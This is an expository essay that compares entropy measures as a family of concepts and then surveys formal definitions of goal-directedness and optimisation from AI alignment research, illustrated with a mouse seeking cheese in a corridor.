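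*A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts* (Haueis, 2021) defends patchwork concepts against eliminativists. Haueis considers a patchwork legitimate if its techniques give reliable results, each patch covers reasonably similar cases, and the properties it picks out are worth knowing about. Patchworks can also go wrong, and *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping* (Novick and Haueis, 2021) studies two cases in which scientists themselves decided to tidy up a patchwork.

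*Patchworks and operations* adds that a shared strategy of reasoning can hold the patches together and guide people who extend the term to new cases. For entropy, one good candidate is to ask how many equally likely outcomes would give the same entropy. Ecologists do this when they calculate an effective number of species, and Boltzmann's formula relates the entropy of a gas to a number of microstates in the same way.

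Anta (2020), in *An Inferential Account on Theoretical Concepts in Physics*, applies the idea of permitted inferences to entropy. He thinks a concept can contribute to a sound inference by connecting to measurements or by fitting with a theory's other concepts. Clausius's entropy does both. For example, it lets us infer that heating a kilogram of water from 303 to 353 kelvin raises its entropy by 0.64 kilojoules per kelvin. Boltzmann's entropy also does both, since his constant links it to temperature. According to Anta, Shannon's entropy does neither in thermal physics, because its formula contains no physical quantity and its related concepts are sender, message, channel and noise. When it gives the right answer for a mixture of two gases, he attributes this to luck. In his doctoral thesis, *Historical and Conceptual Foundations of Information Physics* (Anta Pulido, 2021), he concludes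 that informational concepts have added little to our knowledge of heat.

Anta is right that Shannon's formula alone implies nothing about heat. Jaynes's derivation connects the two by adding the assumption that the probabilities describe the microstates of a body in equilibrium at a known temperature. In the experiment on erasing a fraction of a bit, the minimum work followed Shannon's curve and not the curve for Rényi entropy of order 2. A theorem had predicted this result, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

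His approach is still a useful warning about carrying inferences from one patch to another. Someone who knows that Shannon entropy limits how far a file can be compressed might assume that it also limits how easily an attacker can guess a key. That assumption fails for the faulty device whose key was all zeros a quarter of the time, because an attacker who tries all zeros first will be right a quarter of the time.

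### When rival definitions turn out to be equivalent

Sometimes several definitions are attempts to capture a single concept. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted an exact definition of a function that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand, proposed functions whose values follow from a system of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for rewriting expressions. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These proposals look very different, but by 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that they cover exactly the same functions. The proofs show how to translate between the definitions, for example by turning any Turing machine into a lambda expression that computes the same function, and the reverse.

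Defining the calculable functions as the primitive recursive functions would have been too narrow. Primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those that we can calculate with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that grows faster than any of them, although anyone with enough time and paper could calculate it by fixed rules. If there is one concept to capture, we should expect counterexamples to eliminate some definitions and the rest to converge, as happened here.

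The entropies can't converge in this way. The five measures give five different values for the same coin, so no proof can show that they are the same function. Their disagreement therefore isn't a sign that the subject is immature.

Even the definitions of computability agree only on which functions can be calculated. The number of steps depends on the machine. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a one-tape Turing machine needs a number of steps proportional to n², while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional to n. A linking theorem limits this difference, because a one-tape machine can simulate any multi-tape machine in roughly the square of the number of steps.

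### Four conditions, and how the entropies meet them

These cases suggest four conditions under which having several definitions of a term is a strength:

1. The definitions apply to the same kind of object.
2. Each answers a question that the others don't.
3. Theorems say when they agree and how they differ.
4. Stated requirements exclude some candidates.

If the first condition fails, the definitions may be about different things. If the second fails, some of them are redundant, as with the equivalent definitions of computability. Species concepts do well on the first two conditions but lack the theorems required by the third, so they are closer to a collection than a family. Without the fourth condition, any formula could count as a definition of the term.

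The Shannon, Rényi, Tsallis, Hartley and min-entropies meet the first condition because they all take a probability distribution as their input. Thermodynamic entropy doesn't meet it, because its input is a body in equilibrium, and we calculate changes in this entropy from heat and temperature. We can partly fix this, since such a body has a thermal distribution whose Shannon entropy changes by dQ/T. *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* treats thermodynamic entropy as a special case of Shannon's, for a system in equilibrium with a heat bath. But many things have only one of the two entropies. The letter frequencies of English have a Shannon entropy but no temperature. We could also assign probabilities to the microstates of an exploding gas, but Clausius's definition doesn't apply until the gas reaches equilibrium. Thermodynamic entropy is therefore related to the others only in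 equilibrium, and deriving the relation requires physics.

Different orders of Rényi entropy meet the second condition well. Campbell's coding problem alone gives every positive order its own use, since each order is the limit for a different way of penalizing long codewords. Rényi and Tsallis entropy of the same order meet the condition less well, since they are useful for different questions only when we add or average them. Lazarev's arctangent entropy doesn't yet meet the condition, because it seems to have no use.

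The entropies satisfy the third condition best. Rényi entropies of all orders agree when the possible outcomes are equally likely, and their smooth versions converge over many independent draws. Every additive entropy lies between the min-entropy and the Hartley entropy, so the gap between those two limits how much the choice of measure can matter. The links to thermodynamic entropy are weaker because they depend on physical assumptions as well as proofs.

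The fourth condition excludes some familiar measures of spread. If we mark the sides of a fair coin 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the variance of the result is a hundred times as large, although we are no less certain which side will come up. Variance therefore fails the requirement that a measure stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled. Other requirements are more controversial. Additivity excludes Tsallis entropies of every order except 1, and requiring a plain sum over outcomes excludes Rényi entropies of the same orders.

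The fourth condition can hold even if people accept different requirements, as long as they say which ones they accept. Anyone can save a favourite measure by dropping the requirement that excludes it, but the theorems show what else they lose by doing so. For example, those who give up additivity also give up a measure that can describe a rate.

### Whether the shared name is an accident

A sceptic could say that the entropies only look like a family because they share a name, and that they share it because of a joke. According to *Energy and Information* (Tribus and McIrvine, 1971), Myron Tribus asked Shannon in 1961 how he had named his measure. Shannon said he had considered "information", which he found overused, and had settled on "uncertainty" before von Neumann proposed "entropy" and joked that it would win him every argument.

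Shannon later denied that von Neumann had given him the word. When the engineer Robert Price asked him about it in a recorded conversation, published as Shannon and Price (1984), Shannon was "quite sure" that it had not happened. Price pointed out that Shannon had already used "entropy" in a 1945 cryptography report, where he compared it to statistical mechanics, and said he didn't believe Shannon was in contact with von Neumann at that time. Price had also heard another version, in which Shannon thought of the word himself and von Neumann and others only reassured him.

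The date of the report doesn't settle the matter. In a note supplied to the editor of the published interview, Shannon says that he obtained results with the formula in 1940 and 1941 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Von Neumann was a professor there, so they could have talked about it then. The evidence consists of Tribus's account of what Shannon told him, printed ten years afterwards, and Shannon's own recorded denial, made some forty years after the events. The denial is more direct, but neither is very strong evidence.

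In both versions, the formula came before the name. When Shannon introduced H in 1948, he remarked that it had the form of entropy in certain formulations of statistical mechanics, and gave the H in Boltzmann's H-theorem as an example. So the name reflected a real match between two formulas, though the match had no clear physical meaning until Jaynes's derivation nine years later.

A shared name can also lead people to exaggerate a connection. Tribus and McIrvine write that Shannon's and Clausius's functions are the same function, without the restriction to equilibrium. They also say that in 23 years no one had found a replacement for Shannon's measure "or even a need for one". But Rényi had published his entropies ten years before they wrote this, and Campbell had shown in 1965 that those entropies solve a coding problem that Shannon's doesn't.

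The relations between the entropies don't depend on what anyone calls them. In an overview of how the different notions of entropy are connected, Lesne deliberately relies on mathematical results instead of history. If Shannon had kept the name "uncertainty", his measure would still be the limit of Rényi's as the order approaches 1. The ecologists' Hill numbers are the exponentials of the Rényi entropies, even though they have never had "entropy" in their name.

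## Formal definitions of goal-directedness

Every behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a system maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to anything else. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that any system also maximises a constant function, because every action is optimal if all outcomes are worth the same. Even a stone rolling downhill maximises both functions, so a definition of goal-directedness can't just require that some utility function fits the behaviour. It also needs a way to exclude or discount trivial goals like these.

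*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that is useful for comparing all the definitions. A mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can tell which. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. For contrast, we can add a second mouse that always moves left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, and it perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards moving left. Most people would say that only the first mouse is after the cheese, although it sometimes goes the wrong way.

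Some of the definitions below are of "agents" and others of "goal-directedness", but they all try to say when behaviour aims at something.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Several of the definitions start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict a planet's path from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. An animal's behaviour is usually easier to predict by supposing that the animal has beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do, which he calls taking the intentional stance.

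Trivial goals don't help us predict behavior. For example, we couldn't write down the utility function that rewards a stone's exact path unless we already knew the path. But Dennett didn't say how to measure how much a goal helps, or what to compare it with. Definitions that follow him differ mainly on these two points.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MEG compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system pursues a given utility function, and the other treats every action as equally likely.

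The first prediction needs a model of how something with that utility function would behave. It would be too strict to assume that it always takes the best action, since the mouse makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible, and for each level they take the policy with the highest Shannon entropy. This is Jaynes's rule again, with average utility in place of average energy, and it leads to a similar formula. For a single decision, the probability of an action is

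p_β = e^(βU) / Σ e^(βU),

where U is the action's expected utility and the sum runs over all the possible actions. The number β describes how reliably the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β favours the worst.

MEG uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best:

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p_β − ln(1/n),

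where n is the number of possible actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best prediction is 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500. For a prediction that treats both moves as equally likely, it is −ln 2 = −0.693. The mouse's MEG is therefore

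ln 2 − 0.500 = 0.193.

The mouse's behaviour has the same distribution as the bent coin, and its score of 0.193 is also the relative entropy of that coin with respect to a fair one. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Choosing β afresh each time makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the cheese were worth +2 and its absence −2, the best β would be half as large and the score would still be 0.193. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the score of a mouse that always finds the cheese. The sign doesn't matter either. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.193, because β can be −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

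MEG doesn't rule out trivial goals by itself. It lets us choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and we can leave out the system's own actions:

| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on moving left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0 |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.693 |

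The mouse that always moves left gets the cheese as often as a mouse that moves randomly, so assuming that it wants the cheese doesn't help predict its moves. It gets the maximum score only if we allow goals about movement. If utility could depend on both the position of the cheese and the move, every mouse that follows a fixed rule would get the maximum. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

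If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions. For the cheese, there are only three cases to try, since the mouse can prefer having it, prefer not having it or be indifferent. With several decisions in a row, the maximum possible MEG is the sum of ln n over all of them, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, so ten choices between two actions could give up to 6.93. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task can provide more of it.

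This interpretation also explains some of the measure's weaknesses. A low score may just mean that we measured the wrong variable. The score also depends on the situations the system happens to get into, so two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that the measure gives unintuitive results in some unusual cases and is impossible to compute in others.

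### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier turned Dennett's two stances into two competing hypotheses. A "device" is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" has a utility function and takes a best action for it, except for a fraction ε of the time when it does something else. Before looking at the behaviour, we treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

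P(agent) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents we consider, and D is the same average over all the devices.

These averages can give more weight to simpler rules and goals. In the most general version, a device whose description takes L bits has weight 2^−L. A utility function that spells out a stone's exact path has a long description and so gets very little weight, while a device that follows Newton's laws has a short one. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a huge list of numbers when described as a device, but the goal of winning at Go takes few words to describe. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

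To apply this definition to the mouse, we need a record of what it did, a list of possible devices and goals, and their weights. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten trials, four out of five with the cheese on each side. If the only possible goal is the cheese and all values of ε are equally likely, the probability of this record for an agent is the average of (1 − ε)⁸ε² over ε, which is 1/495. For the devices, take reflexes with a separate, unknown probability of going left for each position of the cheese. The probability of the record is then 1/30 for each side, or 1/900 altogether. If agent and device have equal weight, the probability that the mouse is an agent is 900 / (900 + 495), or about 65%. With 100 trials in the same proportions, it rises to 84%. The agent hypothesis does better because it fits both sides with a single error rate, whereas the reflexes need two probabilities.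 For a mouse that moves left in all ten trials, the probability that it is an agent is about 1%.

These results depend on the lists. If the only device were a reflex that heads for the cheese with a single error rate, it would predict the same moves as the agent, and the answer would be 50% however long we watched. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. They also point out a problem with judging devices by length alone. A program of fixed length can compute the best actions for any goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. To fix this, they penalise devices for running time as well.

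### How many goals a policy serves

Another way to discount a tailor-made goal is to count how many goals a policy would serve. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of picking a policy at random. In the first, every policy is equally likely. In the second, we draw a random reward function, which gives a number to each state of the environment or to each move between states, and then take a policy that is optimal for it. Their measure is the ratio

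G = probability of the policy under the second method / probability under the first.

If G is above 1, the policy is optimal for more reward functions than a typical policy is. A reward function that fits only one policy has little effect, because we would rarely draw it.

Suppose a mouse follows one of four fixed rules: always move towards the cheese, always away from it, always left or always right. If rewards depend only on whether the mouse ends up with the cheese, half of all reward functions give more reward for having it and the other half for not having it. Always moving towards the cheese then has probability ½ under the second method and ¼ under the first, so its G is 2. Always moving left is the best rule for almost none of these reward functions, so its G is 0. But if each combination of cheese position and move has its own random reward, all four rules are equally likely to be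 optimal, and each has a G of 1. So G, like MEG, requires us to decide what goals can be about.

We would also have to decide how to treat the mistakes of the mouse that errs one time in five. Xu and Rivera suggest including policies that are close to optimal, but we would then have to choose how close they must be.

A second version of G favors simple goals. A sparse reward function, which is zero almost everywhere, takes less information to specify than a dense one. Because its rewards are rare, acting optimally for it may also require planning further ahead. This version compares how often sparse and dense reward functions lead to a given policy. In the mouse's world with rewards for outcomes, they lead to each policy equally often, so the ratio is 1 for both policies that are ever optimal.

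In larger environments nobody can count all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from both methods. If the classifier assigns probability c to a policy having come from the second method, then G = c / (1 − c). For the rule of always going towards the cheese, the correct c is ⅔, so G is again 2. For language models, they fine-tune some copies of a model on every token (a word or part of a word) of the training text and others on only a few random tokens. A classifier then learns to tell from the copies' internal activations how each was trained. This is a much looser version of the definition, because training on a few tokens is not obviously like having a goal that concerns only a few states.

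Xu and Rivera also describe a related definition by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For each goal and environment, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system and subtracts the length of the shortest description of that goal and environment. The system's score is the largest of these differences. The subtraction penalises complicated goals directly, but no algorithm can calculate these shortest lengths in general. The mouse would probably score close to zero however reliably it found the cheese, because the program "go towards the cheese" is about as short as any description of its goal.

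### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The definitions above are based on what a system does in its actual circumstances, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues think is not enough. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for stopping the water. But it is not an agent under their definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

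In their own example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If we put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but we make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times out of four.

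Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They draw a causal diagram of the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each of these variables they add a second one for the rule that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is. They then change one rule at a time while holding the others fixed, and record whether the mouse's way of choosing changes. Two further tests separate goals from means:

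- They cut off all the effects of a variable. If the mouse still adapts to changes in how that variable comes about, it values the variable for its own sake. The mouse's position fails this test, because a mouse whose position no longer affects its chance of cheese stops caring about the ice.
- They cut off all the effects of the mouse's choice. If the mouse then stops adapting, it had been adapting because of what its choice could bring about.

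The output is a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. The method excludes trivial goals because the mouse has to respond to changes, and a constant utility function gives it no reason to. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two circumstances.

For the mouse in the corridor, the number 0.8 is therefore not enough information. We would need to know what the mouse does after a change, for example if a moving floor carried it to the opposite end from the one it chose. If it learned to head away from the cheese, and so got it again, it would count as an agent. The mouse that always moves left would carry on as before and wouldn't count. A mouse that adapts but makes many mistakes gets the same answer as one that adapts perfectly, because the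 procedure only detects whether the policy changes. (Kenton and colleagues' proof that the diagram is correct does assume that agents choose optimally.)

We also have to decide how much of the mouse's history to include. An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, most systems that engineers train by rewarding good actions have a fixed policy after training, so only the policy together with the training process adapts. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

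### Consistent interpretations

Instead of testing whether a goal helps prediction, we can ask whether a system's behaviour is consistent with having certain beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for a machine whose internal workings we know. The machine is always in some internal state, which determines its output, and each input moves it to a new state. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the true situation is partly hidden and actions earn rewards. To interpret the machine, we choose a POMDP and say which belief about the hidden situation each internal state stands for. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

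- When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state must stand for the belief that Bayes' theorem gives after that input.
- The output in each state must be the best action for that state's belief.

In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden situations. If the state is 0.5 and input 1 arrives, the machine's rule moves it to 0.648, the same number Bayes' theorem gives for their POMDP. The machine switches from one action to the other when its state reaches 0.1188, which is exactly where the best action changes.

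The beliefs don't have to be true, and the machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. This makes trivial interpretations easy to find. For any deterministic machine, we can let the hidden situation be a copy of the machine's state and reward whatever the machine does in that state. Both conditions then hold automatically. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" for the machine and the interpretation together, so the question is whether a particular interpretation fits, not whether the machine is an agent in itself.

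To apply their definition to the mouse, we need to know its internal states and how they change when it smells the cheese. No interpretation works if the same smell in the same internal state sometimes leads the mouse left and sometimes right, because the two resulting states must stand for the same belief, and each belief has only one action. An interpretation can therefore allow for errors only if the mouse's internal state or what it senses is different in the trials where it goes the wrong way. For example, a draught might sometimes bring the smell from the wrong side.

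*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops the internal states and uses only behaviour, including how the system *would* respond to any sequence of inputs. An interpretation is now an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success, which the system may not be able to observe. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy has a better chance than the system's of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and may be very different from the real one. Because only the first success counts, the attributed beliefs should be updated as if no success had happened yet.

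McGregor and colleagues openly accept trivial interpretations in this framework. We can read the mouse that always moves left as believing that a single step to the right would ruin its chances forever. Any policy without randomness can be interpreted in a similar way, and they prove that a policy is the *only* optimal one in some imagined environment if and only if it has no randomness. A random mixture of two moves is optimal only if both moves are, so we would have to read the mouse that errs one time in five as indifferent between going towards the cheese and going away. It can count as wanting the cheese only if we compare it with a restricted set of policies, such as those that err at least one time in five. The framework allows such restrictions, which can represent limits on memory or skill.

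McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their account lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to say which interpretations are better or more natural. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an observer can attribute beliefs to anything that controls a system by keeping it within set limits, though the beliefs may be trivial.

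### The share of its capability that a system uses

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't much want it, or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

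GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of random actions, and R* is the best average score that the system could get with the capabilities it has. A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated what the system can do.

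Trivial goals don't arise here, because Everitt and colleagues give the model its goal in an instruction and measure how well it achieves that goal. The difficulty is finding R*. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its whole task. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. R* is the average height of the simulated builder's towers.

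To calculate GD for the mouse, we would need to know how well it can locate the cheese. R is 0.8, and R₀ is 0.5 because random moves succeed half the time. If separate tests show that the mouse can always tell where the cheese is, R* is 1 and GD is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, R* is 0.8 and GD is 1. MEG is 0.193 in both cases, because the mouse moves in the same way. The mouse that always moves left has a GD of 0 whenever its sense of smell is better than chance.

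However, the separate tests have to show what the system is capable of. If a mouse also makes little effort when we test its nose, it will seem less capable than it is, and its GD will be too high.

### Inputs and outputs

The definitions need different information and return different kinds of answer:

| Definition | What we have to supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | A policy or a record of behaviour, access to the environment, and a utility function or the variables it may depend on | A number from 0 to the sum of ln n over all decisions |
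| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | A record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, and weighted lists of devices and goals | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| Ratio G (Xu and Rivera) | A policy, its environment, and two ways of drawing policies at random; for language models, internal activations | A number from 0 upwards, with 1 as neutral |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Experiments that change what actions do, with time for the system to adapt | A diagram of decisions and goals |
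| Consistent beliefs (Biehl and Virgo) | The internal states and how they change, a POMDP, and a belief for each state | Yes or no for each interpretation |
| Permissible environments (McGregor and colleagues) | The response to every possible sequence of inputs | A set of interpretations, without a ranking |
| Use of capability (Everitt and colleagues) | A given goal, scores on the task, and separate tests of the relevant capabilities | A number, usually from 0 to 1 |

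## Proofs about goal-directedness and optimisation

The entropies form a family because theorems connect them. Researchers have proved several theorems about individual definitions of goal-directedness, but very few that connect two of them. The most direct attempt to do for goals what Shannon did for information had a mostly negative result.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

In 2023, a year before the paper on MEG, Matt MacDermott and co-authors asked whether we could derive a measure of optimisation from preferences, as Shannon derived a measure of information from probabilities. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they start with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. His measure needs only a ranking of the outcomes. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm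 to base 2. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others by default, the fraction becomes a probability:

optimisation = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least this good).

An action that can lead to several outcomes gets the average of their scores.

Several commenters objected that most of the difficulty lies in specifying the default. Someone who knew exactly how a system worked would expect whatever it achieved, so nothing would count as optimisation. The usual answer is to work out the default as if no optimiser were present, but we then have to decide what to leave out. One commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that the entire problem is finding a default that reflects this difference.

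The measure also does not account for how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores 0.58 bits while the second scores 0.79.

Including the utilities was awkward. John Wentworth had shown that any utility function corresponds to a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more likely. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average length of a code designed for that distribution. This gives an answer in bits, but doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits without changing the preferences. MacDermott and his co-authors tried weighting each outcome by how far it is above the worst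 one. The best outcome in the example then scores 0.81 bits, but adding an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits.

### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

They then wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should take a utility function, a default distribution p over outcomes, and the distribution a that results from an action, and it should meet six conditions:

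1. Continuity: small changes in any of the three make only small changes in the score.
2. Scale: multiplying all the utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Shift: adding a constant to all the utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
5. Monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. Linearity: choosing between two actions at random scores the corresponding average of their scores.

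A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should provide information that expected utility doesn't.

The first six already determine the measure almost completely. By linearity, the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes, just as Shannon entropy is an average of surprises. By monotonicity, these scores must rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved that this happens only if the scores are the utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant, so

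optimisation = c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default),

where c is positive and may depend on the utility function and the default, but not on the action. One choice is to divide by the difference between the best and worst utilities. In the example, the default average is 2.33, so the safe action scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08.

The six formal conditions are therefore compatible, but only a rescaled expected utility meets them, and the seventh condition was meant to exclude such a measure. (Constant utility functions have to be left out because they would break continuity. By the scale condition, shrinking the utilities towards a constant never changes the score, but the constant itself must score 0.) MacDermott and his co-authors regarded this as only moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven, because a cleverly chosen c might still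 make the measure interesting.

### Giving up linearity

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping linearity. His measure gives an action credit only for as much disturbance to the world as its result required. Among all distributions r whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's, we find the one closest to the default:

optimisation = the smallest D(p‖r).

If the action makes things worse than the default, the score is minus the smallest D(a‖r) over distributions r at least as good as the default. This measure meets the other five conditions.

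For the mouse in the corridor, the default is a fair coin. Finding the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.223, and missing it 80% of the time scores −0.193. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an infinite score, because any distribution that gives missing it zero probability is infinitely far from the default in this direction.

Garrabrant's measure is closely related to MEG, although neither publication mentions this. For a single decision and a known utility function, MEG equals the smallest D(r‖uniform) over all policies r with the same expected utility as the actual policy, because the policy with the highest entropy at a given expected utility is also the closest to uniform. In the corridor, where each move leads to one outcome, the two measures differ only in which distribution comes first in D. This is why the mouse scores 0.223 on Garrabrant's measure and 0.193 on MEG, and why MEG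 stays finite for a perfect mouse.

Rényi also gave up the ordinary average, but he kept additivity, required some other kind of mean, and found every mean that would work. Garrabrant's proposal is only a single example, and nobody has proved what else becomes possible without linearity. One could replace D with another measure of disturbance, perhaps a Rényi divergence, which would give a different score for each order.

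The list of requirements also omits additivity, which MacDermott and his co-authors thought the most promising thing to study next. MEG isn't always additive. Suppose a mouse makes independent choices in two corridors, and its utility is the total number of pieces of cheese it finds. It succeeds 80% of the time in one corridor and 50% in the other. Measured separately, the corridors have MEG scores of 0.193 and 0. Measured together, they score only 0.091, because MEG must use the same β for both, and the best fit predicts 65% success in each. If the utility function can value the two pieces differently, the joint score equals the sum of the separate scores.

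### What the theorems about MEG guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of MEG:

- **Invariance.** Rescaling the utilities or reversing their sign leaves MEG unchanged, as with the mouse, and so does adding a constant. The policies with the highest entropy at each level of utility are still the same.
- **Bounds.** MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the available predictions. It reaches its maximum if the system follows a policy that is uniquely the best or uniquely the worst for the utility function.
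- **No score without influence.** If a system's decisions can't affect the utility, its MEG is 0. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only available prediction is the uniform policy.

A fourth theorem compares distant goals with nearer ones. Suppose a decision affects a distant target T only through a nearer variable S, so that once we know S, knowing the decision gives no further information about T. Then MEG with respect to S is at least as high as MEG with respect to T.

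The proof turns any utility function for T into one for S by assigning each value of S the expected utility of T given that value. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so we can use a goal about S to make any prediction that we could make with a goal about T.

For example, suppose a mouse can choose a bowl of cheese, a bowl of bread or an empty bowl, and either food will leave it well fed tomorrow. It always takes the cheese. If we assume its goal is about being fed, we can predict only that it will avoid the empty bowl, so the score is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405. If we assume its goal is about which bowl it gets, we can predict the choice exactly, and the score is ln 3 = 1.099.

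This means we don't need to follow a system's effects indefinitely. If it is goal-directed towards something next week, it must score at least as high with respect to tomorrow, provided that we describe tomorrow fully enough to screen off next week. However, we can't tell from a high score for S whether the system wants S for its own sake or only as a means. Kenton and colleagues' procedure has a separate test for that.

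The theorem resembles the rule that a divergence never grows when someone discards information. But it compares MEG scores for two sets of variables, and doesn't connect MEG to another definition.

### One causal model written in two ways

In Kenton and colleagues' causal diagrams, each rule of the environment has its own "mechanism" variable. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. We can treat the position of the cheese as an ordinary fact that the mouse observes before it moves, or as a rule of the environment to which the mouse adapts by changing its policy. The causal structure is essentially the same, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables, whereas MEG is the same in both.

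The objection is fair, although the distinction is meaningful. Responding to a smell with a fixed reflex is different from learning a new policy after the corridor has changed. But a causal diagram records this difference only if someone labels the variables, so the result depends on how they are labelled before the procedure starts.

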